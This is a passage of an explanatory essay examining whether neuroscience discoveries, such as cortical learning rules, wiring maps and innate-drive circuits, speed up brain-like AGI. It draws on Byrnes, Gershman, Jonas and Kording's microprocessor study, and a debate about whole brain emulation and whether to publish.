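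For models whose designs are public, there is some evidence that mainstream AI has made this progress without help from neuroscience. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues note that most large open models are standard transformers. The leading closed models are harder to judge. Jolicoeur-Martineau could list only a question mark for the number of parameters in Claude 3.7, o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If outsiders don't know even a model's size, they can't tell whether it contains an idea from a paper like *Nested Learning*, which came from Google itself.

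To tell whether the borrowed part helps, someone has to train the model again without it, so even a full description of the design wouldn't be enough. ARC Prize could do this with HRM because Sapient had published the code and a complete run cost about $150. Only the companies that build the largest models are likely to have the money and access to run the same test on them.

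## Does understanding a brain algorithm bring AGI closer, whatever the researcher intends?

Understanding a brain algorithm can bring AGI closer even if the researcher has no interest in AI. But most findings about the brain aren't algorithms that AGI needs, and a finding that helps AGI research won't necessarily make AGI arrive sooner.

Byrnes's claim about intent depends on a short argument:

1. Brain-like AGI needs certain algorithms that the human brain uses.
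2. A published account of one of these algorithms makes it cheaper to build.
3. People who want to build AGI can find the account and use it.
4. The discovery therefore contributes to AGI, whatever its author wanted.

Something like this has happened before on a smaller scale. Hubel and Wiesel wanted to know how a cat's visual cortex works, and about two decades later Fukushima used their results to design a neural network, regardless of why they had studied cats.

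### Doing part of the work and changing the date

A discovery can be part of the work of building AGI without changing when AGI arrives. Suppose brain-like AGI needs n algorithms, and Tᵢ is the year in which builders get algorithm i. They can't finish until they have the last one, and other engineers might build a different kind of AGI before then, in the year T_other. The first AGI arrives in

T = min(max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ), T_other)

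Suppose brain-like AGI needs three algorithms, which builders would otherwise get in 2031, 2035 and 2045. If a neuroscientist publishes the first one in 2028, brain-like AGI still arrives in 2045. If she publishes the last one instead, it arrives in 2035. If engineers turn language models into AGI by 2033, neither discovery changes the date of the first AGI.

In practice, one algorithm may make the others easier to find, and a success would attract money and people. Still, accepting Byrnes's argument is not enough to conclude that neuroscientists are making AGI arrive sooner. Byrnes thinks it is much more likely than not that AGI will eventually be brain-like enough for his work to apply. But people who expect language models to reach AGI first can accept his whole argument and still think neuroscience will contribute too late to matter.

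### Whether data reveal algorithms

The argument assumes that neuroscientists can work out an algorithm by studying the brain. Gershman doubts they can do this by observation alone, because "principles are not resting on the surface of measurement data". Software that searches recordings for patterns doesn't solve the problem, since somebody has to choose what kind of pattern to search for and interpret the result.

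Brain activity, for example, looks partly random. Researchers have suggested that the randomness helps an animal try new actions, escape a poor solution, or weigh several explanations of what it sees. Gershman points out that these ideas usually come from engineering, where people had already found uses for randomness. A neuroscientist who didn't know about those uses might assume the randomness was just noise.

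He makes a similar point about the visual cortex. Models based on Hubel and Wiesel's description explain surprisingly little of its activity, and more recent models do only slightly better than an untrained network. He argues that if looking at the recordings were enough, neuroscientists would have understood this area long ago.

### Neuroscience methods applied to a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on something people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had removed the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed it through a microscope, and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. This gave Jonas and Kording the equivalent of a perfect connectome.

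In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a chip starting up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated these as three behaviours of an animal. They could record every transistor at once and remove any of them. Nobody has data this complete about a mammal's brain.

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with the transistors in a microprocessor that ran three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that many programs use, but a careless researcher might call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stopped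 only that game.

They then treated a transistor switching on as if it were a neuron firing. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as a neuron in the visual cortex responds to an edge. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the transistors they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness.

Another method, *Granger causality*, is supposed to show which parts of a system influence which others. It compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from Y's own past and one that also uses the past of another signal, X. A common measure is

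G = ln(error variance without X / error variance with X)

If including X halves the error variance, G = ln 2, or about 0.69, which suggests that X influences Y. On the chip, this method correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those are real features, but you couldn't learn from them how the chip adds two numbers.

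They concluded that the methods found interesting structure but fell far short of the explanation that electrical engineering students learn. They also warned against generalising too confidently from a chip to a brain, which evolved and works very differently. But the chip should have been easier to understand in several ways, since it has only one type of transistor and no randomness, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

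Neuroscientists can reasonably reply that they design experiments to isolate one function. Jonas and Kording agree that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. They also think a researcher who already understood binary numbers might find an adder by looking for one. This supports Gershman's view that the theory has to come first. The study is good evidence that more data won't reveal the brain's algorithms without a theory, but it does little to show that researchers with a good theory can't find them.

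### Confirming what engineers already have

If the theory usually comes from engineers, neuroscientists will mostly find that the brain does something AI researchers have already thought of, as happened with dopamine and temporal-difference learning. Gershman thinks this convergence is useful because evidence that the brain uses an engineer's algorithm is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for human-like intelligence.

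He says AI's existing tests don't distinguish well between algorithms, so the brain could serve as an additional test. But he warns against reducing that test to a single score, because engineers would then optimise the score.

A discovery of this kind could speed up AGI by keeping builders from pursuing the wrong approach. But they would already have the algorithm, so Byrnes would have to count the neuroscientist's contribution as advice on which algorithm to use rather than the algorithm itself.

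### How much a builder has to understand

Byrnes has a good reply to the objection that the brain is too complicated for this argument to work. Engineers can build a learning system without understanding what it learns. They can write and train a convolutional network to recognise dog breeds, although nobody can explain in full how its millions of connection strengths tell a beagle from a basset hound. Byrnes thinks builders of brain-like AGI will likewise need the brain's learning algorithm long before anyone can explain everything an adult brain has learned.

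Builders can also leave out most of the biology. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes discusses a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters that produces rhythmic activity. Researchers have worked on its wiring for decades and still can't fully explain how it produces the rhythm. But an engineer who needs a rhythm can write

output(t) = sin(2πft)

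where t is the time in seconds and f is the number of cycles per second. Byrnes generalises from examples like this. If a brain circuit does something useful, he argues, people can work out what that is and write their own code to do it, however strange the circuit's mechanism may be.

Byrnes therefore predicts that scientists will find it much easier to understand the main principles of human intelligence than those of a worm with 100 neurons. One reader objected that he was using "key operating principles" in two senses. Byrnes has since clarified that he is comparing an explanation of a particular set of abilities, such as holding a conversation and inventing technology, with an explanation of everything a nervous system evolved to do. The prediction is less surprising on this reading, because the second task is much broader.

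The microprocessor study partly supports Byrnes. An engineer could build a different computer without knowing what any particular transistor in the 6502 does, but she would need the general ideas behind it, such as binary arithmetic and a program stored in memory. The standard methods failed to recover those ideas. Byrnes expects progress from researchers who already know a lot about useful algorithms, neuroscience and psychology, and who look for places where the three fit together. That is compatible with Gershman's view, although there are far fewer such researchers than neuroscientists.

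Byrnes is probably right that AGI doesn't require a full understanding of the brain, but he is less convincing on how close scientists are to understanding the part it does require. He says he has a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that they already vaguely understand how the cortex produces intelligence, and acknowledges that many better-informed people disagree. His optimism, like Hawkins's theory, depends on the cortex doing much the same thing everywhere. If it doesn't, AGI developers may need to discover many algorithms instead of one.

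His reply also narrows his claim about neuroscientists, because if builders can ignore most of the brain, most discoveries about it won't help them. A researcher who finds the cortex's learning algorithm could contribute enormously to AGI without meaning to, but one who spends decades studying the crab's thirty neurons may contribute nothing.

### Whether builders would use the discovery

A neuroscientist might publish exactly what is needed to build AGI in a journal that hardly any AI researchers read. The citation figures suggest this could easily happen, but one interested reader would be enough to keep the work from being overlooked, and some companies are looking. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) quotes a neuroscientist at Flourish, the company developing energy-efficient AI, as wanting to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the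 core algorithm" of the brain. Whether or not it calls its goal AGI, a company with that aim would presumably notice if someone else published the algorithm first.

Builders might also read about the discovery and decide they don't need it. When Harvard set up the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman suggested that its directors limit its computing to the power of a light bulb, since that is all a brain uses. They didn't follow his suggestion. Researchers with plenty of computing power can often get by with inefficient methods, so they have less reason to adopt the brain's.

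If brain research has supplied AI with few mechanisms so far, one explanation is that engineers don't need it. Another, from the 2026 essay, is that neuroscience is difficult and hasn't yet found much worth using. If the second is right, a major discovery could be used quickly even though most earlier findings weren't. The history of AI can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has yet published a complete account of how the cortex learns.

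### A wiring map

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) argues that further wiring maps of the cortex would help only slightly in working out how it learns. Like the MICrONS map, they would mostly show the result of learning. He adds that neuroscientists already have a vast literature on the structure of the cortex and detailed maps of small pieces of it.

Two other cases support him. Scientists have had the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* for a long time, but still find it hard to turn into a working emulation. And when researchers analysed part of the wiring of the 6502 microprocessor, their software sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one.

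A map can still be useful later. Jonas and Kording couldn't have simulated the chip without one, and a neuroscientist with a theory could use a map to test it. But a map alone doesn't describe an algorithm, so it doesn't meet the second condition in Byrnes's argument. It contributes to building AGI only if someone extracts an algorithm from it.

### A learning rule in the cortex

Now suppose a laboratory that studies memory loss discovers how connections in the cortex change when an animal learns. To take an invented example, the rule might be

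Δw = η × a × b × m

Here Δw is the change in a connection's strength, a and b are the activity of the two neurons it joins, m is a signal that spreads through the area when something important happens, and η controls the speed of learning. If a = 1, b = 0.5, m = 2 and η = 0.01, the connection strengthens by 0.01. If nothing important has happened, m = 0 and the connection stays the same.

An engineer could program this rule without knowing which chemical carries the signal m. If a network that used it then learned to recognise objects from a tenth of the usual number of examples, the discovery would meet every condition in Byrnes's argument, even though the researchers were only interested in memory loss. The discovery might also change when AGI arrives, if learning from little data is one of the last problems left to solve.

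However, the rule could be a rough version of backpropagation, and engineers would then already have something at least as good. Or it might be useless without other parts of the system that nobody understands. For example, neurons also change over hours and days as different genes become active. If the brain's ability to learn new concepts depends on those changes, a rule that covers only the connections between neurons would be just one of the algorithms engineers need.

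### A circuit for an innate drive

Finally, suppose researchers find the circuit that makes a lonely mouse seek company. Byrnes thinks circuits like this are mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, evolutionarily old structures deep in the brain, and that they supply the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns. Neuroscientists have written thousands of papers about how the brain learns from rewards, including those on dopamine. Byrnes wants more of them to study how the brain calculates the rewards. They can usually avoid this question in experiments because they already know that rats like cheese and dislike electric shocks.

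An AGI that learns by reinforcement needs some kind of reward, but its programmers can write one without knowing why mice get lonely. This discovery therefore fails the first condition, because AGI doesn't require the algorithm. Byrnes thinks curiosity is different. An agent that is rarely rewarded may never learn much unless it is driven to explore, so a good account of the circuit for curiosity could help people build AGI.

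### Which discoveries should come first

In the January 2026 revision of the conclusion to his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes rates lines of research by how much he wants people to pursue them. He gives five stars to working out the circuits behind human social instincts, and minus five to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms. He also takes a star off a project to check his own claims about the brain, partly because it might lead researchers too close to those details.

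He cares about the order because he expects brain-like AGI to be dangerous. If scientists understood the cortex first, programmers could build a highly capable machine but might not know how to make it care about people. If scientists understood social instincts first, programmers would have some idea of how kindness develops in people before they had to build it into a machine. More time before AGI would also help. Studying social instincts first is an example of *differential technology development*, which means trying to make protective technology advance faster than dangerous technology.

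Byrnes wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, but he thinks the opposite order is likely. He considers the cortex easier to understand, and he thinks almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex and other learning systems. In the discussion under the 2026 essay, he estimates that the parts of the brain that provide innate drives contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year, a rate at which 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

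That is why he is enthusiastic about wiring maps. He expects them to be much more useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem than for the cortex, because the wiring in those two regions reflects innate circuits more than learning. A map could show which groups of neurons are most worth studying, but he thinks researchers would still need a theory of what, say, compassion looks like in a circuit.

The maps may also arrive too late. In 2023 Byrnes said it was "not crazy" to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer who works on such maps at Princeton replied that even a mouse brain might take about a decade, and a primate brain a few decades, because proofreading takes so long. Byrnes hoped that new ways of labelling neurons would make proofreading much faster.

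A deeper problem is that knowledge of human drives might not make AGI safe. Byrnes expects people's social instincts to include hostility towards enemies as well as kindness towards friends, so programmers would have to choose which to copy. They would also need to know how those drives would develop in a mind with very different experiences. The 2026 essay says Byrnes's work on rewards is probably safe to publish because it avoids the central question of how intelligence works. The essay adds that the work may not be able to explain how to make a mind keep its values as it changes, for the same reason.

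Byrnes replies that nobody expects parents to guarantee what future generations will value. Parents try to raise children with good dispositions and hope that these lead to good decisions. That standard is sensible for children but less reassuring for a machine that might become far more powerful than everyone else. Byrnes expects the effort to fail, but says he doesn't see an alternative with better odds.

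One reader of Byrnes's post on wiring maps suggested that neuroscience could also make AI safer by letting an AI study an emulation of a human brain to infer what people value. This might work even if the emulation were too slow for any other use, but someone would have to create it first.

These priorities depend on Byrnes's views about danger as well as his views about the brain. George and Byrnes could agree that a theory of cortical learning would bring AGI closer, but George would see that as a success. Someone who expects AGI to come from language models has less reason to worry about the order of discoveries and could choose projects for their medical or scientific value.

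### Whether emulation research would produce AGI first

The 2026 essay argues that people who want to emulate a whole human brain could also contribute to AGI unintentionally. Its author thinks a true emulation could be very good for humanity, because it would be a person with human values who could think quickly and improve their own mind, but sees danger in what researchers would have to discover on the way.

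Researchers working on brain emulation would gradually learn to imitate parts of the brain, such as a single neuron over a long period or a small piece of cortex. AI companies could use these *partial emulations*, or the methods for making them, well before anyone could emulate a person. The author thinks that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be good, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. Since a difficult project is much more likely to get partway than to finish, the author expects work on emulation to do more harm than good.

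Suppose a team can model how a patch of cortex responds over half a second but not how it changes overnight. They might fill the gap with an artificial network, trained until the model behaves usefully. The result would combine part of a human brain's algorithm with something that isn't human. It might be a capable AI, but the team could no longer assume it had human values, which was their reason for copying a brain.

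The team could try to avoid this by copying only the brain's fast electrical activity and leaving out the slower processes of learning. The essay's author thinks such a copy might behave like the original person for 30 seconds but not for ten hours, because it couldn't form lasting memories or new concepts. It would be about as useful as the language models people already have.

Another possibility is to copy the whole brain without trying to understand it. Byrnes thinks this is impractical. He says that the fastest modern computer couldn't run *Pong*, a video game from 1972, at normal speed if it had to simulate each transistor. Jonas and Kording's simulation of the 6502 chip was also too slow to play the games for long. To make a brain emulation fast enough, researchers would have to work out which details they could leave out, and in doing so they would learn how the brain works.

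Byrnes therefore agrees with the essay about projects that aim to emulate a whole person, but not about projects that only make wiring maps. Byrnes thinks the maps would do much more for safety than for AI's abilities, and that small laboratories have already measured most of what a larger map would reveal about a column of cortex. The essay's author is less sure and distrusts this kind of reasoning, arguing that AI safety researchers have often accepted a little progress in AI's abilities in return for progress in safety, and have usually misjudged the trade. Byrnes accepts that many such arguments were bad but says people still have to judge each one on its merits.

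The essay's argument is persuasive for a project that gets close to a working human emulation, because anyone who could reproduce a person's ability to learn would almost certainly have learned something useful for AI beforehand. It is much less persuasive for early progress. A model of one neuron could be extremely accurate and still be no use to engineers, because they can build capable systems from much simpler units. The author also says they are far from an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

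*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If so, companies would have little commercial reason to finish one. But the risk described in the essay would remain, since a company could still take one useful algorithm from the research.

### Whether to publish

If a discovery can help people build AGI whatever its author intended, good intentions don't make it safe to publish. Byrnes tries to say as little as he can about the details of how the cortex learns. Astera has promised to do its neuroscience openly.

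One argument for openness is that other people can check whether a result is real. After Sapient released the code for its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, ARC Prize showed that the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. A company that kept such a system secret might have gone on believing in the hierarchy, and investors might have paid for it. Jonas and Kording's study also depended on other people's careful reconstruction of a chip.

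Openness also matters for medicine. A theory of how the cortex learns might help doctors treat brain injuries or dementia, so a delay in sharing it could harm patients. That harm would be hard to justify if the theory turned out to have no use in AI, as has usually happened so far.

Secrecy may not prevent AGI either. If several laboratories are close to the same discovery, keeping it secret may gain only a year or two. During that time, the company that has it could build on it while safety researchers elsewhere couldn't study it. Byrnes points out that nobody could publish AI safety work if they had to avoid even the faintest chance of speeding up AGI. He also notes that the United States once tried to restrict the export of an algorithm, and that the attempt failed in practice and in court.

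The case against openness is that nobody can take back a published algorithm. A delay of a year or two could be valuable if people used it to prepare, and researchers can always publish later. The essay says treaties, professional norms and social pressure could slow the spread of dangerous ideas considerably, though not forever. Byrnes thinks that is extremely unlikely, partly because researchers are good at presenting work on AI's abilities as work on safety.

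Both sides can apply different rules to different discoveries. The case for publishing is strong for a circuit for loneliness, which AGI doesn't need, and fairly strong for a wiring map, which other researchers can use to test their theories. It is weakest for a short learning rule that already works in a computer, because any competent engineer could copy it within days. A laboratory that found such a rule could test whether it outperforms backpropagation and consult people outside the project before deciding whether to release it. It would be better to agree on that procedure in advance, because researchers will find it very hard to keep quiet just after making the discovery of their careers.
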